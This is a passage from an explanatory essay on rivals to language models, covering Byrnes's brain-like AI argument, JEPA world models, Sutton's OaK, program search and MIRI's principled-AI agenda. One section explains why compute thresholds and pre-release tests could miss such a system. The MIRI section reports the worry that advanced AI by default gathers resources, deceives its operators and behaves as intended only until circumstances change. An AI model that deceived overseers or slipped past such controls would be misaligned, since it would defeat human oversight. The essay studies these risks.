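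His main reason is that he believes there is a simple core of intelligence. He adds that language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to develop its abilities from nothing. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took little more. He thinks any flaw that could stop a brain-like system short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

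Once the system reached human level, its developers could also enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and combine what the copies had learned. Progress would be slow only if some other obstacle kept an already impressive system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes cannot think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the outline. His failure to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists, though, because nobody knows the algorithm.

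### Why has nobody found it?

An obvious objection is that if a vastly more efficient method existed, somebody would have found it by now, because it would make so much money. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano and refers to a 2021 debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how abruptly AI would advance. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long expected a sudden jump. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

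The suitcase shows that a simple idea can go unused for a long time, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to look for it. Byrnes's mathematical examples are less open to that objection. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, he cites the study of cause and effect, where statisticians were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Such cases show that a simple answer can elude many capable people, but not how often a long search ends in one, because the list leaves out searches that ended in a complicated answer or none.

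Nuclear chain reactions are the closest parallel. Byrnes grants that they had to wait for advances in nuclear physics, and suggests that general AI may depend on a similar advance in understanding. Physicists built a working reactor only four years after the discovery of fission in 1938, which supports the idea that progress can be quick once the key insight arrives. But the atomic bomb took a project with more than 100,000 workers, so exploiting such an insight can still take a large effort.

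Byrnes thinks the brain is his best answer to the objection that researchers would have found such an algorithm by now. They have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns and have failed, although a solution plainly exists. Their failure therefore cannot show that there is nothing to find, but it does suggest that the next few decades of searching could fail too.

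### Greenblatt's case for slower progress

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply to the essay. He thinks a much stronger form of the objection is that somebody will have a worse version of the new method before anyone has a complete one. An early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, but already beat them at some tasks. Developers would run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects that a much bigger cluster will produce a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

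He does not accept that a simple core implies quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they still took years of research. He also doubts that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability, because chess and Go programs took many years to do so.

Greenblatt quantifies this by measuring skill in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a population. He places a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. From published training curves, he estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the full gain of 5.5 would take roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that is matching top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held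 for the full gain, it would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times the compute.

Even that factor might not cause a long delay if Byrnes were right about the starting point. Forty thousand times his ten chips is 400,000 chips, which the largest AI data centres can match. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how inefficient the first working versions would be.

Byrnes replied that mixing in imitation would make a brain-like system worse. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she can ask him what he means. A module in her brain that forced her to repeat his words in similar situations would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answered that developers need not use human data the way a brain would, as long as they find some way to benefit from it. Greenblatt's assumption seems safer, since the companies already own the data and the models trained on it.

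Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well until a different method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison favours his own view, because it implies that language models will first automate a good deal of human work and that their successor will then need vast computing resources to beat the best people. That would be very different from a breakthrough on one graphics card.

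### Could people understand what evolution built?

Byrnes's case also depends on people being able to work out the brain's algorithm. Azerbayev (2022) calls this the legibility hypothesis, the claim that the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome is clear enough for people to deduce and rebuild. He presents it in a dialogue between Gottfried, who believes general AI needs a conceptual breakthrough, and Edmund, who believes in scaling up neural networks.

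Gottfried points out that a child can recognise giraffes after seeing one photograph. Edmund replies that comparing the child with a network is unfair, because the network starts blank while the child inherits the results of millions of years of trial and error. Gottfried answers that researchers need not repeat the search, since they can copy its result from DNA. Edmund objects that evolution never selected the algorithm for being easy to understand, and that it may involve notions entirely alien to people. Gottfried cites the Python interpreter, a complex program of about one megabyte that a single programmer wrote. Edmund says this only shows that people can write programs they understand. He asks instead how likely people are to decipher a program picked at random from all programs as complex as the brain's. Gottfried puts the chance of success at about 95 per cent and Edmund at about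 1 per cent, and each says that his view of how to build AI depends on his estimate.

Edmund is right that a short description can be hard to understand. The rule "halve an even number; triple an odd number and add one" fits on one line, but nobody has proved that repeating it always leads to 1. Anyone can still run the rule without that proof. Similarly, to copy the brain, researchers would need to know which of its features matter and how they fit together, but perhaps not why the result is intelligent. Edmund's comparison to a random program is also too pessimistic. Evolution makes small changes to something that already functions, and the cortex contains far more repetition than a random program would, if Byrnes is right about it.

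Neuroscience has so far provided little support for Gottfried's view. Byrnes himself reports that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another, and that they have produced only toy simulations with no practical use. He concludes that the discovery is still to come. But the evidence would look the same if there were no compact algorithm to discover and cognition were as messy as the rest of biology. The immune system, for instance, relies on many kinds of cells and chemical signals, which biologists can't derive from any short principle. Although the genome's 750 megabytes is very little room for an adult's knowledge, it is plenty for thousands of separate mechanisms, so the genome's small size doesn't rule out the same being true of the brain.

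Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raised a version of this worry, arguing that evolution can only keep changes that help at the time, so the brain probably consists of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there were, say, twenty, researchers might find a few, build a system that was impressive but slow or expensive, and then spend years finding the rest. The commenter allowed that a single innovation might still provide most of the benefit. A different reader replied that researchers copying the brain need not follow the order in which it evolved. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

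Byrnes answered that a half-finished system might well exist for years without impressing anybody, because to impress people it would have to do things that language models cannot. This is a good reply, and it gets stronger as language models improve, since a rival can then make more progress before it attracts attention. But it fails if developers can add the first few innovations to a language model and sell the result. Byrnes doubts that they can, because he thinks the cortex matters most and AI companies already know about the other useful parts of the brain, such as its feedback loops. If the brain is untidy, that would weaken his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years more than his claim that a better algorithm exists.

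### What regulators would miss

Governments can try to oversee advanced AI by monitoring large data centres or training runs above some amount of compute. If Byrnes's estimates are right, both methods would miss the system he fears. A threshold set at GPT-4's training compute would be a thousand times too high, and ten H100s are too cheap and too common for anybody to track.

Other forms of control would be difficult too. Tests before release might come too late, because Byrnes thinks superintelligence could emerge while its developers were still experimenting. Capability tests would also be less informative for a system that keeps learning, since it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Restricting research would mean policing people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. Byrnes recalls that the United States once restricted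 exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he considers most dangerous, who can present their search for a replacement as a safer alternative.

If Greenblatt is right, data-centre rules would be much more useful, because the first dangerous version of a new method would need a large cluster and governments would have a year or more to see it coming. Byrnes would rather put the effort into getting safety research ready before the new method looks important.

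### Byrnes's view in 2026

Byrnes held to his position as language models improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he asked whether a new kind of AI needs many years of small improvements before it becomes efficient, a question left over from his exchange with Greenblatt. He was inclined to think that researchers working within a paradigm soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. If so, a brain-like system would reach its full efficiency soon after it first worked. He thought the history of language models supported this on balance, but he said he was far from expert on the subject and did not consider such analogies strong evidence either way.

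He added that a brain-like system should improve even faster than language models did, because it would not depend on training data and experiments on it would need very little compute. The second reason depends on his estimate of training compute, so it adds no independent support.

In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argued that language models still get most of their ability from imitating text, despite the growing role of reinforcement learning. He drew a comparison with mathematics, which people built up over centuries by adding new concepts to earlier ones. AlphaZero showed that reinforcement learning can produce knowledge on that scale, overtaking centuries of human chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. In language models, he said, reinforcement learning only adjusts knowledge that people created. One reader objected that a small adjustment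 can matter a great deal, because general reasoning methods take up far less information than facts do, and Byrnes largely agreed.

He also restated his belief that people can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He said he was giving this opinion without defending it. By then he had stopped saying that language models would plateau, because he thought they could keep improving in many respects without acquiring this ability, and he admitted that their progress would probably have surprised him. In 2025 he had expected the question to be settled "quite soon". A year later he found it hard to predict from this supposed limit what language models would fail to do. He was confident that they would never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but he only leaned towards thinking that they could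 not wipe out humanity. His claim is difficult to test, because language models could take over a great deal of human work without proving him wrong.

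## Rival research programmes: world models, learning from experience and program search

Nobody can test Byrnes's algorithm yet, because nobody has found it. Other critics of language models have built prototypes. Yann LeCun builds systems that learn by predicting how a scene will change. Richard Sutton and David Silver want machines to learn from the results of their own actions, and François Chollet wants them to search for short programs. In the spring of 2026 investors put more than two billion dollars into two companies founded on these ideas, LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, so the neglect that Hooker described is no longer complete.

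### Predicting what matters in a scene

LeCun left Meta to build AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he considers large language models a dead end. In September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that these models offer no viable path to human-like intelligence, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

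LeCun argues that a model wastes effort when it has to predict unnecessary detail. A video generator must predict every pixel, including details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Someone trying to catch a ball in that field needs to know only where the ball is going. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact description of the scene and ignores the rest.

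A JEPA has two main parts. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor takes the representation of what the camera has seen and guesses the representation of what it has not. Training reduces

loss = size of (predicted representation − actual representation)

The encoder learns at the same time as the predictor, so it can drop the grass, which only makes prediction harder, and keep the path of the ball. But it can also drop everything, giving every picture the same representation, so that the prediction is always perfect but the model is useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it.

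Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025), including LeCun, tried the idea on a large scale in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid parts of video clips and trained a transformer of up to a billion parameters to predict representations of the hidden parts, using more than a million hours of internet video. To prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a second copy of the encoder whose weights lag behind those of the first. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter network to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the scene. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no labels for the task or for success.

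To control an arm, the program encodes a photograph of the desired result and then repeats four steps:

1. It draws 800 random candidate movements.
2. For each one, it predicts the representation of the scene that would follow.
3. It keeps the candidates whose predicted scene is closest to the goal and draws new ones around them, for ten rounds.
4. It carries out the best movement and takes a new picture.

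Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the robot recordings. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a network that learns to copy recorded movements, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent, although it was first trained on over a million recorded movement sequences, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's robot stage. Ten trials per object in each laboratory are too few to give exact percentages, but the gap is large.

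The comparison with Cosmos, a video generator with seven billion parameters, is more relevant to LeCun's complaint. Planning one movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. A full attempt to pick up and place an object takes 18 movements, which means 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the task. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, and a more practised team might get better results. Still, the result is good evidence that predicting pixels is a wasteful way to plan. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which do not predict pixels.

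V-JEPA 2 also beat a system built on a language model at predicting what a cook in a video would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged across types of action, against 27.6 per cent for the language-model system, which has eight billion parameters. Even the 300-million-parameter version of V-JEPA 2 scored 32.7 per cent. But the test covers only kitchens and a fixed list of actions, and accuracy falls when the model has to predict further ahead.

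That decline also affects planning, because each prediction builds on the one before and errors accumulate. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with their length. For the pick-and-place task, the researchers had to supply two photographs of intermediate stages as well as one of the final result. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

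### A world model on one graphics card

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun again a co-author, went in the opposite direction and made the whole system tiny. It has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It also replaces the usual collection of tricks against collapse with one extra term:

loss = prediction error + 0.1 × departure from a bell-shaped cloud

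To keep the program from giving every picture the same representation, the extra term pushes the representations to spread out evenly in all directions, forming a cloud of points that is dense in the middle and thins towards the edge. Checking the cloud's shape in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the program projects it onto 1,024 random lines and checks that the points on each line follow the normal bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if every possible projection has the right shape, the cloud does too. The method has only one setting that matters, compared with six adjustable settings in the loss of the closest earlier method, so it is much easier to tune.

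LeWorldModel made each plan in less than a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder had already trained on about 124 million images. It succeeded more often than DINO-WM at pushing a simulated block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target, while DINO-WM was slightly better at handling a cube in three dimensions. LeWorldModel did worst, relative to its rivals, at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the extra term causes this by forcing the model's representations of a scene with very few variables to spread across many dimensions.

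They also tested whether the model had learned any physics. Its prediction error rose sharply in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object only changed colour. So the representation tracks where things are better than how they look, as LeCun would want. All the experiments used simple simulations, short horizons and recordings that already covered most of what could happen.

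*LeWAM* (2026) adds a policy, a network that directly proposes promising actions, and trains it together with the world model on a shared encoder. The search can then start from these proposals instead of random guesses, and the world model predicts where each action would lead.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) raises an objection that applies to every JEPA: its predictions are lists of numbers that people cannot read and ordinary software cannot use. An engineer who wants to know why a robot dropped a cup cannot see what the model expected to happen. A model can instead predict in the compact representation and then reconstruct a video from the prediction, so that anyone can compare it with what happened. PAN 2, an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, takes this approach, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Reconstructing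 the video uses some of the computation that a JEPA saves.

The narrowness of the tasks is a bigger problem for LeCun's larger claim, because a system that can move cups may still be far from able to found a company or prove a theorem. When Assran and colleagues wanted V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, they connected it to a language model, and the combination set records for systems of about eight billion parameters. That suggests world models could become part of current systems at least as easily as they could replace them. JEPAs also differ only modestly from current systems. They have a new training objective and a separate planning stage, but V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel are both transformers that learn by gradient descent. If LeCun is right, the field is training its networks to predict the wrong things.

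### Learning that never stops

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and defenders of current methods often cite his *Bitter Lesson*. He thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

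Sutton and Javed base their diagnosis on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that goes out of date. Even if a delivery robot learned a city perfectly, its knowledge would become outdated as roads closed and customers moved. Language models mostly learn before their release and keep the same weights afterwards. On this view, developers pay to train a model whose knowledge ages, and then have to pay to train it again. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data, meaning machine-generated training examples, "a big mistake".

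Developers have a practical reason for freezing the weights. When a network trains on new material, gradient descent changes weights that older skills depend on, and those skills can disappear, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that repeatedly resets the few units that contribute least to the network's output to new random values during training. These resets give the network a steady supply of unused capacity.

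The published experiments on continual backpropagation, however, test whether a network can keep learning new tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others trained ordinary networks on a long series of small tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early in the series to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth task, roughly the level of a network with no hidden layers. Resetting units prevented most of that decline. An agent that learns for years must also keep what it already knows, and staying able to learn does not guarantee that.

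OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's plan for a complete agent, which he presented in a 2025 talk as a cycle of five steps. A household robot, for example, would first construct a feature, which describes some aspect of its situation, such as whether the kettle is hot. It would then set itself the subtask of making that feature true. By trial and error, it would learn an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Next, it would learn a model of the option's consequences, such as that the water boils after about three minutes. Finally, it would plan with that model, treating "boil the kettle" as a single step in making tea. Whether the tea is made can then become a feature, and the cycle builds larger abstractions out of smaller ones. All parts of the agent learn continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also adjusts as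 it learns.

OaK is a detailed plan, but two parts it needs are unfinished: deep networks that can learn indefinitely without losing old skills or the capacity for new ones, and a dependable way to invent useful features. A robot could construct endless features that are of no use, such as whether the kettle is to the left of a spoon. OaK is therefore a research agenda, with no complete agent to compare with a language model. It is also uncertain how far OaK departs from current methods. Continual backpropagation is gradient descent with an addition, but an agent that sets its own subtasks and never finishes training would differ greatly from any current product.

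Silver is better known for results, having led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind those game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, a European record for a first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion (中财网, 2026, *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能*). Four of the six cofounders who joined in September came from DeepMind, where some had worked on a program that beat skilled players of the video game StarCraft. Press reports up to that month describe the company's funding, staff and computers, but no system it has built.

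AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it learned in an unusually favourable setting. A chess program can play millions of games in a simulator that matches real chess exactly, and the rules determine who has won. A robot that tried one household task a minute, nonstop, would need almost two years for a million attempts, and somebody would have to define success for each task. A simulator would speed this up, but if Sutton is right about the big world, no simulator is detailed enough. He and Silver agree that machines should learn from experience, but they may therefore disagree about where that experience should come from.

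AlphaZero replaced human data with computation, and Ineffable Intelligence seems likely to do the same. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Success would then show that human text is unnecessary, but not that the current paradigm uses too much compute. Language models already undergo reinforcement learning, so Silver is mainly proposing to drop their initial training on human text.

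### Searching for programs

Chollet thinks deep learning stores knowledge in a wasteful form. ARC Prize describes ordinary training as gradually shaping a curve in many dimensions. Given a new input, the network estimates the output from the nearby part of the curve, which works well where there are many examples and poorly where there are few. A network learning to reverse lists of numbers, for example, may need thousands of examples and still fail on a list longer than any it has trained on. A one-line program can reverse a list of any length, and three examples may be enough to identify that program.

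The puzzles in Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, reward this kind of learning. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. A program search tries combinations of basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area", until one turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid.

Program search is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of operations. In an invented example with 100 basic operations, there are 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to the five most plausible operations at each step, fewer than ten million programs would remain, and a computer could check them all. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is working on combining search and deep learning in this way, using networks to guide the search.

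The best-documented results come from other groups. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. It uses a language model to write candidate programs, then trains the model further on the record of its own searches. With open models, it solved up to 52 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, without human-written operations or solutions. But SOAR still relies on what the language model learned in pretraining, so it improves the current paradigm by adding search. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, took third place with a much more radical design. It trains a new network for each puzzle, without pretraining, and looks for the most compact description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It solved 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

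Program search is further limited outside puzzles because it needs a quick and exact way to tell whether a candidate program is right. ARC-AGI provides one, as does much of mathematics and programming, but nobody has an exact test for a good essay or a wise business decision. It is also hard to build a program that recognises cats from raw pixels out of any short list of operations.

### Tiny networks that revise their answers

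Very small neural networks have produced the strangest results in this area. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to get round a limit of the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Language models get round this by writing out their intermediate reasoning, but Wang and colleagues argue that this is slow, needs a lot of training data and is easily derailed by a single wrong step. Their network does the extra steps internally.

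Wang and colleagues modelled the two modules of their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) loosely on the brain's fast and slow rhythms. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow one stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update once, which gives the fast module a new starting point. After a few such cycles the model produces an answer. An outer loop feeds the model's internal state back in for another attempt, up to 16 times, and training corrects the weights after each attempt. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 34.5 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model.

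The ARC Prize Foundation then tested HRM on puzzles that it keeps off the internet, and published results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The score fell to 32 per cent, which the foundation still thought impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 per cent.

The foundation also changed one part of HRM at a time to find out which parts mattered. When it replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score dropped by only about five percentage points, and the comparison favoured HRM, which used more computation. The outer loop, which HRM's designers had not emphasised, mattered far more. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better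 than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass in the test. An employee of Ndea, which has a competing approach, led this analysis, but the foundation published its code so that others could check.

HRM's repeated updates tend to settle into a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged. A later study, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), reports that HRM has several fixed points for a puzzle, some of which correspond to wrong answers. The model usually stops at the one nearest its starting state, which the study likens to guessing. Changes based on this finding improved HRM considerably, so the flaw can be at least partly corrected.

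In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) took the simplification further. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters or fewer, depending on the task. It keeps the question, its current answer and a scratchpad in memory. It updates the scratchpad six times, revises the answer, and repeats. After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 87.4 per cent of another 423,000, against 55 per cent for HRM. Most of that gain came from removing a shortcut. HRM computes slopes only for its last two steps, on the assumption that its state has already settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that it generally hasn't. When she gave TRM the same shortcut, its accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent. Accuracy also fell, to 79.5 per cent, when she used four layers instead of two, probably because a larger network memorises more and generalises less with so few examples.

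The published scores on Chollet's puzzles compare as follows.

| System | What it starts from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, published scores | 27 million random weights | 40% | 5% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million random weights | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million random weights | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | a new network for each puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |
| SOAR | a pretrained language model | up to 52% | – |

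The raw scores somewhat overstate the small networks' ability. At test time, both HRM and TRM solve many altered copies of each puzzle and choose the answer by vote. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that this procedure accounts for a substantial part of TRM's score.

A more important limit is that HRM trains on the same puzzles it is tested on. It trains on each test puzzle's example pairs, which the rules allow, but never on the answer it has to produce. When the foundation removed all the other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. Most of HRM's success therefore came from learning each test puzzle individually rather than from skill carried over from other puzzles. When it answers, HRM receives only the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the example pairs, so it has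 to learn during training which transformation belongs to which number. It therefore has to be trained again before it can attempt a new puzzle, whereas a person or a language model can work directly from the examples.

These results show that gradient descent can extract a rule from a handful of examples without pretraining, which many people would have doubted. The foundation compares this to program search, with the network's weights as the program. But the researchers supplied some of the understanding by adding rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of every puzzle to the training set, which taught the network that orientation and colour seldom affect the rule. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that help counts as a prior. It is easy to provide for grids, but nobody knows which changes to a legal contract or a medical history would be equally harmless. HRM and TRM are neural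 networks that learn by gradient descent, so they are closer to current methods than their scores might suggest, and much closer than pure program search is.

### How they compare with frontier models

None of these programmes has published a system that matches a frontier model on a broad task at equal cost. The small networks came closest to a direct comparison, because they were tested on the same puzzles as language models. In 2025 TRM scored higher than o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both versions of the ARC-AGI test. Since then, leading language models have solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 for less than the $1.48 per puzzle that HRM cost. But HRM's total of $148.50 for 100 puzzles included training the model from scratch, while the price of using a language model excludes hundreds of millions of dollars of development. If development costs were included, HRM would be far cheaper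 for someone who wanted to solve only these puzzles. However, the language model can also write software and discuss history, which HRM cannot do.

Induction Labs, a small company, has made the most direct recent claim to have beaten a frontier model by learning from experience. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, a model explored a computer's command line by choosing its own actions, and reached up to five times as many different situations as a fixed strategy did. The company then trained a world model on this experience alone and reports that this model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a command line. The figures are the company's own, the task is narrow, and the article gives no costs. The article says that this stage of training used no human supervision, but not how much the model had already learned from human text.

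Money may soon make better comparisons possible. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised more than it costs to develop a leading language model from scratch, so if neither has results after several years, lack of funds would not be a good explanation. It is too early to count a lack of results against them. Michael Rabbat, a cofounder of AMI Labs and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building and gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

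## The view that AI could be built from understood principles instead

LeCun, Sutton and Chollet hope for machines that learn more from less. Some AI safety researchers have wanted to abandon current methods for a different reason: nobody can say why a large trained network does what it does, because no programmer chose its weights. That reason would hold even if the replacement were slower and more expensive. In a principled design, the system's reasoning would follow an idealised algorithm that its builders understand, so they could check the steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried hardest to build such a design.

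### Why opacity matters

MIRI (2018) warned that gradient descent, like evolution, might produce a system that pursues something other than what it was selected for. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people want ice cream and use birth control. If the two goals coincided during training, an AI system could behave exactly like one with the intended goal until circumstances changed. MIRI thought that even if current systems became much more robust, a general AI of the same type would still be too opaque to make safe.

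Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, shared much of this worry. According to Jessica Taylor's 2017 analysis of his long disagreement with MIRI, both sides believed that a highly intelligent AI can have silly goals, and that very advanced systems will by default gather resources and deceive their operators. They also agreed that the highest-scoring way to meet a simple objective is usually one that people would hate, and that patching one such fault tends to lead to others. MIRI wanted to solve these problems by understanding reasoning well enough to build a mind from that understanding, whereas Christiano wanted to make the most effective methods safe, whatever they were.

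### Minimax and the limits of a clear plan

MIRI's researchers believed that something can look messy just because nobody has yet found the simple principles behind it. A researcher might observe how thinking feels from the inside and refine those observations into an ideal procedure. Taylor's example was minimax, a method for playing games. Someone could in principle have discovered it by noticing that players think "if I go there, she will go here".

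Suppose a player can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. With invented numbers, the resulting positions are worth this much to the player:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Move B | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. Move A is therefore worth 2 and move B is worth 4, so the program plays B. In a longer game, it works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest value on the opponent's turns and the highest on the player's.

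If the program makes a strange move, its builder can trace the decision to a particular reply and value. The builder also knows how the program will choose in untested positions. A network that had learned from records of good play might also choose B, but its developers would have little besides its past results to explain that choice or predict others.

However, minimax leaves out much of what makes a player good. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking five moves ahead for each side without shortcuts means considering nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ lines of play. Chess programs therefore have to stop searching before the end of the game and estimate how good each position they reach is. The strongest programs now use trained networks for these estimates. A person can still check how the search combines the estimates, but not why the network gives a position a high score.

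MIRI hoped to find principles for that kind of judgement too, and one of its topics was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory covers ignorance of facts, such as tomorrow's weather, but assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. The definition of π fixes its trillionth digit, yet someone who has not computed it can sensibly give each possible digit a 10 per cent chance. A developer could train a network to make such guesses without anyone learning what makes a guess good. Presenting MIRI's view, Taylor wrote that real understanding could lead to "much more principled algorithms". MIRI did find a theory, logical induction, of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. It regarded this as progress in understanding, but conceded that working machine-learning researchers had no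 use for it.

The opposing intuition is that good reasoning is as untidy as biology, an objection that Byrnes also faces. Taylor drew support for it from the history of AI. Researchers have often worked out how people do something, idealised it and programmed it, but the resulting systems have not always been the most capable. The success of deep learning suggests that learning is usually the best way for machines to acquire good rules of reasoning. If so, insisting on understanding every rule will produce a weaker machine.

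The disagreement narrowed on questions without quick answers. Training requires a score, and Taylor counted a task as a learning problem only if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks' work. Nobody can score a plan for the next century that way. Yet people reason successfully about distant galaxies they will never visit, so some simple rules of reasoning must carry over to cases without direct feedback. Christiano mostly agreed, and favoured theoretical work on finding such rules. Taylor suggested that theorists might find rules that work in principle but need far too much computation, and that developers might then train networks to imitate them. In that case, theory would guide the training without replacing it.

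### Dewey's doubts

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who ran technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, published his doubts about the theoretical research at MIRI, which the project funded. He agreed that developers should be very worried if they cannot describe what an advanced AI is doing in a way that justifies confidence. But he was not convinced that a complete theory of reasoning would provide such a description.

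Dewey knew of no complete theory of this kind that had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computation. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. Even if researchers could describe a network as a rough approximation of ideal reasoning, they might learn nothing about how it could fail. An approximation that real computers could run might also lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

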